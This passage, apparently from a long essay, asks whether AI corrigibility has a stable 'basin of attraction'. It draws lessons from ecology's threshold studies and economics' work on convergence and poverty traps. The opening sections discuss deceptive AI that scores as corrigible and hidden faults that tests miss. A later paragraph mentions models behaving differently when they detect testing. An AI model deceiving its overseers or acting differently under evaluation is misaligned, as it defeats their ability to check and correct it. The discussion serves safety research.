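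Byrnes said he would happily accept the basin claim if developers had a perfect meter for corrigibility and trained the AI to score higher on it. Training tends to improve whatever is being measured. But corrigibility depends partly on motives, and a deceptive AI can get the same score as a corrigible one by taking the same actions. Without such a meter, the AI has to monitor itself. It must understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to preserve it. New knowledge can disrupt any of these, including the self-monitoring meant to detect the disruption.

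Shah saw this as the general problem of keeping any goal stable, which he expected systems to get better at as they became more intelligent. Byrnes worried that an AI might become dangerous before it is smart enough to keep its goals from drifting, and building more capable systems doesn't necessarily reverse that order.

Experimenters have measured the edge of a basin for yeast in a laboratory, but nobody has located that edge for corrigibility. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed from CAST, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

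### The overseer's own values

A perfectly corrigible lineage still does what its overseer wants, and the overseer may want the wrong things. Wei Dai raised this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. Overseers may give too much weight to a current ideology, ignore arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as reading a message that an AI has optimised to persuade them.

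Dai treats the overseer and the AI as one system with distorted values. That system can recover only if there is a second basin, around the overseer's true values. But that basin would also help developers who try to give an AI good values directly, so Christiano's argument would no longer favour corrigibility so clearly.

One commenter thought Dai had overlooked a difference between corrigible lineages and others. An AI that copies its own values into its successor passes on its mistakes, but in a corrigible lineage every model consults the same overseer and so avoids inheriting its predecessors' errors. The overseer plays the same role as the fixed reference data in Zhao and colleagues' proof.

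This is a good answer to the worry that models will add their own errors, but not to Dai's worry, because a bad reference draws every model towards the wrong place. It also assumes that AI systems don't change the overseer's preferences. The commenter thought an AI would have to go far out of its way to change them, which seems too optimistic, since even honest advice changes what people want.

Demski was more hopeful about the second basin, as long as people are careful in the right way. They could build a system that looks for mistakes in its reasoning, using its best current idea of what a mistake is, and revises that idea as it learns. If it starts with good enough principles, it might remove mistakes faster than it introduces them. Dai doubted that humanity would be that careful. He thought at most the equivalent of three full-time people were studying the relevant philosophical questions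 in relation to AI risk.

Another commenter thought distorted values would be an existential problem only if they became permanent, and that corrigibility makes this less likely. Dai disagreed, because an overseer who doesn't want to hear counterarguments can make a mistake permanent even with a corrigible AI. He suggested that an AI that learns people's values might be safer in this respect, because developers could examine what it had learned about how people change their minds and might notice that something was wrong.

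The meaning of "true values" is also unclear. One commenter knew of no way to identify them except as the values people converge on when they reflect in the way they most endorse. By this definition, true values always have a basin, because if reflection doesn't converge, there are no true values. One can still ask whether different attempts at reflection lead to the same values. To study this, the commenter proposed surveying people, sending them on retreats for moral reflection, and checking whether their initial answers predict the values they end up with.

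### After developers have fixed the visible faults

Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, helped persuade Harms that the basin metaphor was flawed. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, published in December 2025, he describes the supposed basin as an ordinary engineering process in which developers test an AI, find problems, work out the causes and design fixes. He expects this process to solve the detectable problems quickly but stop helping before it solves the main ones.

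Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can easily find leaks and drag there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they also need to work out how waves, salt and rust will affect it. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought deeply about why it does what it does. Gillen thinks developers lack the theory to predict what happens then. They also tend to fix a fault by training against examples of it, which may remove the symptom and destroy the evidence but leave the cause in place.

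The two-number rule that exposed the gap in Goertzel's argument illustrates this well:

(u, v) → (u/2, v)

Let *u* stand for the faults that tests reveal and *v* for those they miss. If *u* starts at 8 and halves at each step while *v* stays at 3, the total falls from 11 to 7, 5 and 4, then levels off near 3, even as test results approach perfection. Gillen is most concerned about faults that tests miss and that an AI would have no reason to correct even after careful reflection.

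The AI might help to reduce *v*. One commenter suggested that as conditions change, an AI could notice early signs of trouble and alert its developers while it still wanted to. Gillen agreed this was possible but thought such changes are usually quick, because people generally realise all at once that they don't endorse a habit. Others pointed out that people often take a long time to drop such habits, and that those who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen thought the religious comparison was decent, with the developers as the pastor who tries to intervene, and conceded that intervening sometimes works.

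Dearnaley, whose own argument relies on the AI for much of the repair work, objected that more capable systems could do more of it. Gillen answered that he was worried about people's ability to correct course, not the amount of work. Seth Herd, who had earlier been optimistic about roughly this kind of basin, agreed with Gillen that "there really isn't much of a basin".

Pessimistic claims need the same scrutiny. Gillen concludes that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail", in the sense that the intended corrigibility won't survive the change in conditions. He reached this view by imagining how an AI's design might go wrong without failing any test, and judging roughly how plausible each possibility was. He gives examples of such faults but no probabilities, and the result is very sensitive to them. Suppose there are 30 possible hidden faults:

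| Chance of each fault | How the faults are related | Chance of having none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | independent | 4% |
| 1% | independent | 74% |
| 10% | all occur together or not at all | 90% |

Gillen calls his estimate extremely rough and warns of bias in both directions. People who search for flaws may invent implausible ones, but they will also miss flaws they can't imagine. He advises readers to do the exercise with their own ideas about how an AI would work internally. This supports serious concern, but "near guaranteed" conveys more confidence than a gut-level estimate can justify.

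It is also hard to say what would count against his conclusion before it is too late. He expects the warning signs to disappear after a few rounds of fixes, so he and someone who believes in the basin both predict that an AI will behave well in tests. Harms's opposing force has a similar problem. When Harms proposed CAST, he knew of no published experiment that had demonstrated the force, though he thought it should be detectable even in agents without advanced planning abilities.

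Gillen agrees that better tests, and better tools for examining a model's internals, improve the odds a little. He thinks the benefit levels off quickly, so a decision to continue should depend on how much risk remains at that point. In the two-number rule, the remaining risk comes from *v*. The basin argument works only if *v* is small or shrinks, but Gillen expects it to stay large. The tests developers use to track progress measure only *u*.

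## How ecologists tested claims about stability and thresholds

Ecologists have argued about stability, basins and thresholds for decades, and they too started from intuition. Complex ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs are common in nature, which led ecologists to suppose that complexity makes an ecosystem more stable (Jacquet et al., 2016). Ecologists have since turned many such claims into ones that experiments or field data can contradict, and these tests have given little support to some of the best-known claims.

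### May's condition

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, examined the intuition with a mathematical model. He considered a community of species at equilibrium and asked whether their populations would return to it after a small disturbance. In his model, *S* is the number of species, *C* (the connectance) is the probability that any two of them interact, and σ measures the strength of a typical interaction. May assumed that each species would return to equilibrium if left alone, and set the strength of this tendency to 1. He then drew the interactions at random, with helpful and harmful effects equally likely. If there are many species, the community is almost certain to be stable when

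σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable when σ√(SC) is above 1.

The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. Each species is affected by about *SC* others, and the combined strength of those effects grows only with the square root of their number. The community is stable if the combined effect is weaker than each species' own tendency to return to equilibrium. With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, each species interacts with about ten others, so σ must be below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same connectance, it must be below 0.1. Adding species or links therefore makes a random community less stable. Stefano Allesina's lab calls this result hard to reconcile with the diversity of nature and says the debate it started continues today.

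Natural communities aren't random, though, and May pointed out that the arrangement of links affects stability. In one set of computer experiments, communities of 12 species with a connectance of 15% were almost never stable. When the species were split into three separate groups of four, with about the same number of links overall, 35% of the communities were stable.

Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, dropped May's assumption that the effects two interacting species have on each other are unrelated. Predator-prey pairs, in which one species gains and the other loses, make a community more stable, while pairs in which both gain (mutualists) or both lose (competitors) make it less stable. In the example with 100 species, if the strengths follow a normal distribution, the community can remain stable with σ up to about 0.87 when every pair is a predator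 and its prey, but only up to about 0.13 when every pair is mutualistic. So whether a complex community is stable depends on the kinds of interaction in it, which the word "complex" doesn't specify. Allesina and Tang were also surprised to find that giving a predator-prey network a realistic food-web structure makes it less likely to be stable.

Interactions can matter in lineages too. Suppose a model has two flaws, and each would halve every generation without the other. If each flaw also adds 0.6 of its size to the other in the next generation, a model that scores 1 for both has a successor that scores 1.1 for both, and the flaws keep growing. A team that studied each flaw only in models without the other would conclude that the flaws shrink.

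### Seventy concepts of stability

Ecologists also used the main terms of the complexity debate in different ways. *The stability-diversity-complexity debate of theoretical community ecology*, a philosophical analysis, attributes the debate's conflicting findings to a lack of clarity about the concepts of stability, diversity and complexity.

In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) counted 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts. They judged the general term "so ambiguous as to be useless" and proposed replacing it with the names of particular properties. Constancy means staying essentially unchanged, resilience means returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance, and persistence means continuing to exist. A forest that burns down every century and grows back is resilient but not constant.

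They also wrote a checklist for stating the situation to which a claim applies: the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, the spatial scale and the temporal scale. "The lake is stable" specifies at most the spatial scale. A claim that specifies all six might be that the total amount of algae in the whole lake will return to its average for the past ten summers within two years of a single large fertiliser spill. Somebody could test this claim and find it false.

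Finally, Grimm and Wissel asked whether the speaker had inferred the stability of the whole system from one property in one situation. The lake might recover from a spill but not from the loss of its fish. Similarly, a lineage that recovers from a few flattering training examples might not recover from a successor that hides its mistakes.

### Two states under the same conditions

Ecologists say that a system has alternative stable states if it can settle into either of two states under the same conditions. Each state then has its own basin of attraction. The standard example is a shallow lake, which can be clear and full of plants or murky and full of algae. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains how each state maintains itself. In murky water, plants don't get enough light to grow. Waves and feeding fish then stir up the unprotected mud on the bottom, which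 makes the water murkier. The tiny animals that graze on algae have no plants to hide in, so fish eat most of them. In a clear lake, plants hold down the mud and take nutrients from the water.

If lakes can be stable in either a clear or a murky state, a lake's history matters as well as its present conditions. Suppose both states are possible when a litre of water contains between 50 and 200 micrograms of phosphorus. A clear lake then stays clear until phosphorus rises above 200, but once it has turned murky, it stays murky until phosphorus falls below 50. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. It makes mistakes hard to undo, because bringing phosphorus back to just under 200 doesn't make the lake clear again.

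Beisner and colleagues (2003) noted that ecologists used the term "alternative stable states" in two contexts and disagreed about what counted as evidence. In one context, something pushes populations to new levels while conditions stay the same, and in the other, the conditions change. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) thought the idea was important but accepted that field observations could provide only hints of alternative stable states. A sudden change in a lake might be a response to a sudden change in its surroundings.

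In 1983, Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa set out stricter requirements for claims about alternative stable states. Two states count as alternatives only if they occur under identical environmental conditions. A state counts as stable only if it persists through at least one complete turnover, in which all the original individuals die and are replaced. Otherwise, a state might look stable only because long-lived individuals survive, even if they leave no successors.

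When Robert Paine removed predatory starfish from rocky shores in his experiments, some mussels grew too large for starfish to eat, and they survived after the starfish returned. But young mussels couldn't grow large while starfish were present, so the large ones weren't replaced as they died. The shore was slowly returning to its old state, even though it looked as if it had moved to a new stable one.

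Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, applied these requirements to 35 experiments of four types:

| Test | What the experimenters do | Found two states | Found only one | Not a valid test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discontinuity | Change the conditions slowly, then change them back, and see whether the system switches at different points | 1 | 0 | 1 |
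| Non-recovery | Disturb the system and see whether it returns | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | Start from different states under the same conditions | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Random divergence | Treat several copies identically and see whether they end up in different states | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Fourteen experiments were not valid tests, mostly because they were too short. Of the other 21, 13 showed alternative stable states and 8 did not. One positive result came from Arctic salt marshes, where land that geese had grazed heavily did not recover. Plants there probably help maintain the soil they need.

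Ten of the 12 valid laboratory experiments found two states, but only three of the nine valid field experiments did. Schröder and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference. Laboratory communities are often artificial, and constant conditions may allow two states where natural variation would prevent them. Alternatively, the states may exist in nature but be harder to detect there. They concluded that researchers have to demonstrate alternative stable states separately for each system.

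### The edge of a basin in yeast

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) measured a basin of attraction directly. They grew baker's yeast in sucrose, which yeast breaks down outside the cell. Each cell benefits from sugar its neighbours have broken down, so yeast grows about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones.

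Every day, the experimenters moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, they moved one part in 750, so the population had to double about nine and a half times in a day to get back to its previous size. A dense population could do this, but a sparse one couldn't and shrank further each day.

Ecologists started populations at many different densities and followed them for about six days, comparing each population's density from one day to the next. They found two fixed points, where the ratio between consecutive days' densities was 1. Populations near the higher fixed point returned to it, while the lower one was unstable and marked the edge of the basin. Populations that started above the edge survived, and those that started below it died out. Among identical populations that started close to the edge, some survived and others died because of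 small random differences.

They repeated this at eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, survival depended on the starting density. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the edge of its basin rose, until the two met and the basin vanished. Beyond that point, every population collapsed. A simple model of yeast growth fitted these results, and its parameter values agreed well with separate measurements of growth. Losada had no separate measurements to check the constants he took from fluid dynamics.

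The map of the basin also made a prediction about disturbances. If the basin shrinks as dilution increases, a shock that a population survives at low dilution should kill it at higher dilution. The experimenters added salt for one day, and this is what happened. (They called the size of the basin "resilience", although Grimm and Wissel had used that word for returning to a reference state.)

The team also looked for warnings that a population was close to collapse. Near the point where the basin vanishes, a population should take longer to recover from small disturbances. Using at least 46 populations at each dilution factor, they found that relative fluctuations in density became more than four times as large, and went from persisting for less than two days to persisting for more than a week. Another proposed warning sign, a change in the asymmetry of the fluctuations, didn't appear. Ecologists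 have since found that the usual warning signs don't always precede a collapse and sometimes appear when none follows.

Even in this system, the threshold is uncertain. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018) reports that yeast was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, and that a fitted model put the tipping point at about 1,505. The paper describes this estimate as uncertain, and noise makes measurements hardest near the threshold. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* (2023) reanalysed the original data and used 1,600 as the critical value. The evidence supports a threshold between 1,400 and 1,600 better than it supports exactly 1,505 or exactly 1,600.

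A basin could also have different widths for different kinds of disturbance, as Demski suggested for human values. *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation* (2015) reports a test of this in cells with an engineered gene network that has two stable states, one of which makes them glow brightly. The experimenters disturbed the cells in eight ways, including heat, alcohol and salt, and counted how many switched to the other state. A single basin edge fitted all eight results. The average brightness of the cells that hadn't switched barely changed as the edge moved closer, so it couldn't be used as a warning that the cells were becoming easier to switch.

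### The textbook lakes

Shallow lakes are ecologists' most cited example of an ecosystem with alternative stable states. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) looked for two such states in data from 902 lakes, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the United States. The data included 2,986 summer averages of nitrogen, phosphorus and chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains.

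Data from a single year can't show whether lakes stay in one of two states or follow one smooth relationship between nutrients and algae, because weather and other temporary influences scatter the measurements widely. Averaging over several years should remove this temporary variation, leaving two groups if there are two states and bringing the lakes closer to a single line if there is one smooth relationship. Davidson and colleagues first checked this reasoning on simulated lakes, some with two states and some with one.

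The real lakes behaved like the simulated ones with a single state. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in the five-year averages. Neither the amounts of algae nor the deviations from the line relating algae to phosphorus formed two groups. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the theory "does not stand the test of time".

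That conclusion is a little too strong. The method might miss states that are close together, because the two states in the main simulation were far apart. At 1.6 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, the average in the real lakes, the simulated algae measure would be 64 in one state and 242 in the other. The theory also predicts two states only at intermediate nutrient levels. When Davidson and colleagues restricted the data to a narrower range, the overall pattern was similar, but only 27 lakes had five-year averages. Still, the result is a serious problem for the claim that most shallow lakes have two persistent states.

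Attempts to restore lakes provide more direct evidence. Removing fish that eat tiny grazing animals can make a murky lake clear, and supporters of the theory cited these successes as evidence. But without a reduction in nutrients as well, the lakes typically became murky again over five to ten years. The clear state therefore failed the test of non-recovery, which requires a lake to stay in its new state after the intervention ends.

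Davidson and colleagues accept that plants help to keep water clear and that algae help to keep it murky, but they dispute that these effects are strong enough to maintain two states for many years. The argument for a basin around corrigibility has a similar gap, because it describes a stabilizing effect without showing that the effect is strong enough to create a basin.

### A search through 4,601 results

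*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand et al., 2020) examines how often thresholds appear across ecology. It combines 36 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of one kind of environmental pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing. Together, they provide 4,601 measurements of how strongly an ecosystem responded to a pressure of known size.

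They applied three tests to each of the 36 meta-analyses. First, they checked whether responses changed as the pressure increased, which happened in 23. Second, they checked whether responses also became more varied, as they should if some ecosystems had crossed a threshold while others hadn't. Variation changed significantly in eight meta-analyses, but in three of them it rose only at the most extreme pressure, and in two it fell. The other three, on the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals, and fertiliser on microbes, were consistent with a threshold. Third, they looked for two separate groups of responses, and didn't find them in any of the 36.

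Pooling data from different ecosystems can hide their thresholds. If ten lakes each jump from clear to murky at a different level of pollution, their average murkiness rises smoothly as pollution increases, even though each lake changes abruptly. Hillebrand and colleagues' own simulations showed that modest amounts of noise can also hide thresholds. Finding no separate groups is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are rare, but much better evidence that managers can't locate a threshold from this kind of data, which was Hillebrand and colleagues' main practical point.

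Lade and colleagues (2021) replied that extensive evidence shows thresholds in particular ecosystems, and that failing to find them in pooled data doesn't invalidate that evidence. They also said that knowing a threshold might exist can be useful even if nobody knows where it is. In behavioural experiments, people who knew that a threshold existed limited how much of a shared resource they took. *Special feature* (2021), an overview of studies of long-term ecological records, also cites Hillebrand and colleagues and responds that lake sediments record several past ecosystem reorganisations that short studies could miss.

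Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) replied that they had claimed only that thresholds are hard to detect, not that they don't exist. They pointed out that the people in those experiments had been told there was a threshold, whereas managers of real ecosystems rarely know this. They also worried that people treat limits as targets. For example, when scientists give a range for a sustainable catch, officials tend to set fishing quotas near the top of it. A focus on thresholds can also lead people to overlook damage that builds up gradually.

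They also doubted how much a list of positive cases can show. Researchers can publish a dramatic collapse more easily than a study that found no threshold, so nobody knows how many negative results are missing. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy development* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022) developed this point by distinguishing demonstrating a theory, which means collecting cases that support it, from investigating it, which means finding the proportion of all relevant cases that do. Its co-authors included Hillebrand and researchers from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where Lade also worked. Fifty examples of a threshold are much stronger evidence that thresholds are common if researchers examined 60 ecosystems than if they examined 5,000. Similarly, a few examples of AI models that corrected a flaw in their successors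 would show that this can happen, but not how often.

Ecologists still disagree about how common thresholds are, how to detect them and how useful the idea is, but this dispute is narrower than the old one about whether nature is stable. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* (2024) describes threshold responses as common but difficult to predict. The idea also remains influential in policy. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), the next report on climate science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change will have a chapter on tipping points.

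### Why yeast is easier to test than a lineage of AI models

Dai and colleagues could locate a basin because they could count cells, start a population at any density and see the outcome within a week. The lake and threshold studies lacked this control, but they had hundreds or thousands of cases and a prediction about what the data would look like if the theory were true. They also used simulations to check how easily their methods could miss an effect.

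AI developers have far fewer cases. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and training one is so expensive that they rarely repeat it to see whether the result would be the same. This makes it hard to tell whether a good outcome came from a safe starting point or from luck. If 46 lineages start in the same state and all end well, one can be 95% confident that the risk of failure from that state is below about 6%. With only one such lineage, the risk could be as high as 95% at the same level of confidence.

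Conditions also keep changing in AI development. The yeast got the same medium every day, but each new AI model may be trained with more computing power, different data and new methods. That would not meet Connell and Sousa's requirement of identical conditions, so if two lineages end up with different values, the cause could be where they started or how their developers trained them. Schröder and colleagues also noted that when conditions change faster than a system can settle, it never reaches its stable states, however many there are. In that case, what happens over the next few generations may matter more than where the system would eventually settle.

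Researchers can get around some of these problems by training many copies of small models under fixed conditions. But their results may not hold for the largest models, just as laboratory results in ecology haven't always held in the field. A model's behaviour may also change when its inputs indicate that it is being tested, a problem ecologists don't have with yeast. Economists who look for poverty traps are closer to AI developers' position, because they have a limited number of countries to study and can't rerun any country's history.

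## How economists tested convergence and poverty traps

Economists have quantified two claims that resemble those about AI lineages. The first, convergence, is that the gap between poor and rich countries shrinks over time. The second, the poverty trap, is that people below a certain level of wealth stay poor while those above it prosper, which makes that level the edge of a basin of attraction. Economists still disagree about both claims, but they can use data to debate them.

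### A steady state and a speed

The claim that poor countries catch up comes from Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, which Romer cited as an example of good practice. In the model, a country gains capital, such as machines and buildings, when people save part of what they produce, and loses it through wear. Each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, so the capital lost to wear eventually equals the capital added through saving.

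Suppose output is the square root of capital, people save 30% of output, and 10% of capital wears out each year. A country with capital of 1 produces 1, saves 0.3 and loses 0.1, so its capital grows by 20%. With capital of 4, it produces 2, saves 0.6 and loses 0.4, so its capital grows by only 5%. With capital of 9, it saves 0.9 and loses 0.9, so its capital stays the same. Economists call this fixed point a steady state. It is stable because capital grows towards 9 from below and shrinks towards it from above, as in a country with capital of 16, which saves 1.2 and loses 1.6.

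If people save only 20% of output, the steady state is 4 instead of 9. A country that reaches it stops growing, even if a richer, thriftier country is still growing. Economists therefore distinguish unconditional convergence, the claim that poor countries grow faster than rich ones, from conditional convergence, the claim that each country approaches its own steady state and grows faster the further it is below that state.

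Lineages could differ in the same way. Suppose two companies' lineages both follow the rule e(next) = 0.8e + b, with b = 1 at one company and b = 3 at the other. Both converge, but to errors of 5 and 15.

Barro and Sala-i-Martin's *Convergence* (1992) calculated how fast a country should approach its steady state. It measured the country's gap from that state in logarithms, so that equal percentage differences count as equal distances. In the model, a gap close to the steady state shrinks each year to about e^(−β) times its size, where β is the speed of convergence. The speed depends mostly on how quickly returns to capital diminish, which economists can estimate from the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For machines and buildings that share is about 0.35, which gives a β of 12.6% a year and closes half the gap in 5.5 years.

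The data contradicted this prediction. Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated a convergence rate of around 2% a year, which corresponds to a contraction factor of 0.98 and a half-life of about 35 years. To fit this result, they suggested counting education and skills as capital and raising capital's share to about 0.8. The broader definition is reasonable, but they chose 0.8 to match the observed speed, so the match doesn't test the model.

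They estimated the speed with and without adjusting for differences in steady states:

| Sample | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98 countries, 1960–85 | −0.37% | 1.84% |
| 20 OECD countries, 1960–85 | 0.95% | 2.03% |
| 48 US states, 1963–86 | 2.18% | 2.36% |

The negative figure means that rich countries grew slightly faster than poor ones. For countries, the adjustment used school enrolment, government spending, political instability and a measure of market distortions. The adjustment mattered most for the 98 countries and least for the US states, as one would expect if steady states are similar across the US states but not across the countries.

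The result depends heavily on this adjustment, though. Barro and Sala-i-Martin calculated that if the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had been approaching the same path as the United States at 2% a year, their income per person would have grown by more than 6% a year, but it grew by only 0.8%. One can always explain such a shortfall by saying that a country has a low steady state, just as someone defending a claim about a basin can always say that a failed lineage started outside it. The explanation is informative only if there is evidence of the country's steady state other than its growth. School enrolment in 1960 at least predates the growth it helps to explain.

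Shocks that hit many economies at once can also distort the estimates. In the 1920s the estimated speed of convergence across US states was −1.2%, apparently because farm prices collapsed and the poorer states depended on farming. In the 1940s, when farm prices rose, it was 3.7%. Once Barro and Sala-i-Martin adjusted for each state's mix of industries, their estimates for different periods ranged only from 1.4% to 3.6% and were statistically consistent with a single speed.

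Later estimates mostly fall between 1% and 3%, according to the World Bank book *Global Productivity*. The book's own estimate of the conditional convergence rate rose over time, reaching 1.5% a year in the most recent decade it covers. *Is the Speed of Convergence Constant?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, points out that most of this research assumed the speed doesn't change.

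### Countries that trade places

Tests of convergence usually compare countries' growth with their initial income. If the line through the data slopes downwards, poorer countries grew faster. Quah (1993) objected in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* that such a slope doesn't show that countries are becoming more alike. The fallacy is named after Francis Galton, who noticed in the nineteenth century that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. People's heights don't become more similar as a result, because parents of ordinary height sometimes have very tall children.

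Consider four countries, with income per person in thousands of dollars:

| Country | Income at the start | Income at the end | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| B | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| D | 40 | 30 | −10 |

The poorest country grew and the richest shrank. The best-fitting line has a slope of −0.4, so each extra $1,000 of initial income goes with $400 less growth. But the countries end with the same four incomes in a different order, so the spread hasn't narrowed. If we run time backwards, the slope is still −0.4, and the countries also seem to converge towards the past.

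Barro and Sala-i-Martin explain why a downward slope is compatible with a constant spread. Convergence narrows the spread, but random events such as harvest failures widen it again, and it settles where the two effects balance. The same is true of lineages. Suppose k is 0.8 and each generation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, independently in each lineage. Lineages that start identical will then drift apart until the standard deviation between them is about 1.67.

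Economists now distinguish beta convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster, from sigma convergence, in which the spread of incomes across countries narrows. Barro (2012), in *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*, found that the spread across 25 countries had been fairly stable since 1870, and considered this consistent with beta convergence. Quah studied more directly how the whole distribution of incomes changed, and found a tendency towards divergence. Beta convergence is relevant to whether a poor country can expect to recover from a bad decade, but it doesn't show that world inequality is falling.

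Measurement error makes the problem worse. If statisticians underestimate a country's initial income but get the next figure right, the country appears to grow faster than it did. Barro and Sala-i-Martin checked for this by comparing incomes at the start of one decade with growth in the following decade, so that a temporary error in the first figure couldn't affect the second. For the US states this gave a convergence speed of 2.8%, compared with 2.4% by the usual method, so temporary errors had probably not produced the result.

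An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a team gives 100 models a noisy test of honesty, picks the ten with the lowest scores and trains a successor from each. The successors will score better on average even if they are only as honest as their predecessors, because some of the ten scored low by chance. The team can avoid this by testing every model twice, using one score to pick the models and the other as the starting point for measuring change.

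### Twenty-five more years of data

Studies in the 1990s found that poor countries in general were not catching up, which encouraged economists to develop explanations, including models of poverty traps. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) repeated the tests with 25 years of new data and found a trend towards unconditional convergence from 1990 and actual convergence from 2000. Poor countries had begun to grow faster, and growth in the richest had slowed.

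They also examined the factors that earlier studies had adjusted for. Investment, population growth and education predicted growth about as well as before, but the link between growth and many other factors, such as policies and institutions, had become much weaker. Adjusting for those other factors therefore made less difference, and the unconditional rate moved towards the conditional one. The earlier studies may have been right about 1960 to 1985, but anyone who had treated their result as a permanent law would have forecast badly, and AI training methods change much faster than national economies.

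*Converging to Converge?*, a published comment, attributes the new result to Kremer and colleagues' omission of country fixed effects, which give each country its own constant to represent all its lasting characteristics, measured or not. With fixed effects included, the comment reports no major change in the pattern of convergence. But fixed effects can mislead when there are only a few observations per country. Each country's estimated long-run level then lies in the middle of its own data, so the country can seem to be returning to that level when it is only wandering. In *Convergence and Modernization*, Barro (2014) argued that fixed effects give a misleadingly high speed of convergence for data since 1960. He preferred an estimate of 1.7% without them, and thought they were more appropriate for countries with data going back to the nineteenth century, where he found 2.6%.

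Another comment, *Growing Pains?*, accepts that countries have converged but notes that inequality within them rose at the same time. Countries' average incomes can therefore converge while many poor people benefit little.

### A threshold that keeps people poor

Solow's model has only one steady state above zero because returns to capital always diminish. A poverty trap can arise if returns increase over some range. Suppose a woman in a village can work as a day labourer, which requires no capital, or keep cows, which pays better but requires owning at least one. If she can't borrow and earns too little to save for a cow, she remains a labourer. A neighbour with the same abilities who inherits a cow might earn enough to buy another.

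A graph of people's future wealth against their present wealth is then S-shaped. It has a stable fixed point at low wealth, another at high wealth, and an unstable one between them. As with the yeast, the unstable point is the threshold between the two basins.

If such traps exist, a single large gift could lift someone out of poverty for good, while a series of small ones might have no lasting effect. Kraay and McKenzie (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Do poverty traps exist?* and were sceptical. Traps in which people stay poor because their businesses are too small seemed rare and mostly confined to remote or disadvantaged areas. They also noted that incomes seldom stagnate as standard models predict. They thought the most plausible traps were geographic, in which people are poor because of where they live, and that helping people to migrate might do more good than a big push in aid.

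Poverty traps are hard to detect by watching people who are already poor, because people whose only steady state is low, since they are less productive, will also stay poor. Researchers have to see what happens when poor people suddenly become richer. If each person has only one steady state, the gain should fade, but if there is a trap, those who cross the threshold should keep getting richer. However, large windfalls are rare among the very poor, and few people will be near any threshold because they move away from it in both directions.

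### Cows in Bangladesh

*Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) avoided both difficulties. The Bangladeshi development organisation BRAC gave very poor women a choice of assets worth about 9,000 taka, or US$490 at local purchasing power, along with training and some temporary support. Nine in ten chose a cow. The researchers randomly selected 20 areas to receive the programme in 2007 and 20 to receive it later, and followed about 6,000 very poor households, some for 11 years.

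Before the programme, one large group of households in the villages had almost no productive assets, another had a lot of land and livestock, and hardly any were in between. The gift moved more than 3,000 households into this middle range. Balboni and colleagues plotted each household's assets four years later against its assets just after the gift. The curve was S-shaped, with an unstable point at 9,309 taka ($504), slightly more than the price of a typical cow. Households below this threshold lost an average of 14% of their assets over the four years, while those above it gained 16%. By 2018, the gap between the two groups had widened by a further 10,700 taka.

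The suggested explanation was that a cow isn't enough by itself. A household that already owned a cart could take milk to a distant market, and one with a shed could keep the cow healthy. Most households that remained below the threshold had owned nothing before the gift and fell short by only about 300 taka, roughly the price of a cart.

Unlike Losada's 2.9013, the figure of 9,309 taka came from measurements of the people it described, but its apparent precision depends on the method. Balboni and colleagues got almost the same threshold from a flexible curve and a cubic equation. Their standard errors imply a 95% range of about 9,030 to 9,600 taka for the flexible curve and about 5,000 to 17,000 taka for the cubic.

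The researchers assigned the gift at random, but the comparison between households above and below the threshold depends on the assets that households owned beforehand, which were not randomly assigned. Households with carts may also have been more skilled or better connected. But in the areas that received no gift, households with slightly more assets were not pulling ahead, and the S-shape remained after adjusting for education, health and similar characteristics.

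### The dispute over 9,309 taka

Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, found no convincing evidence of a threshold in any of seven similar programmes, one each in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and another in Bangladesh. They acknowledge that the data might be too noisy, or that the gifts might not have brought households close enough to a threshold. They then reanalysed the original data and raised two objections.

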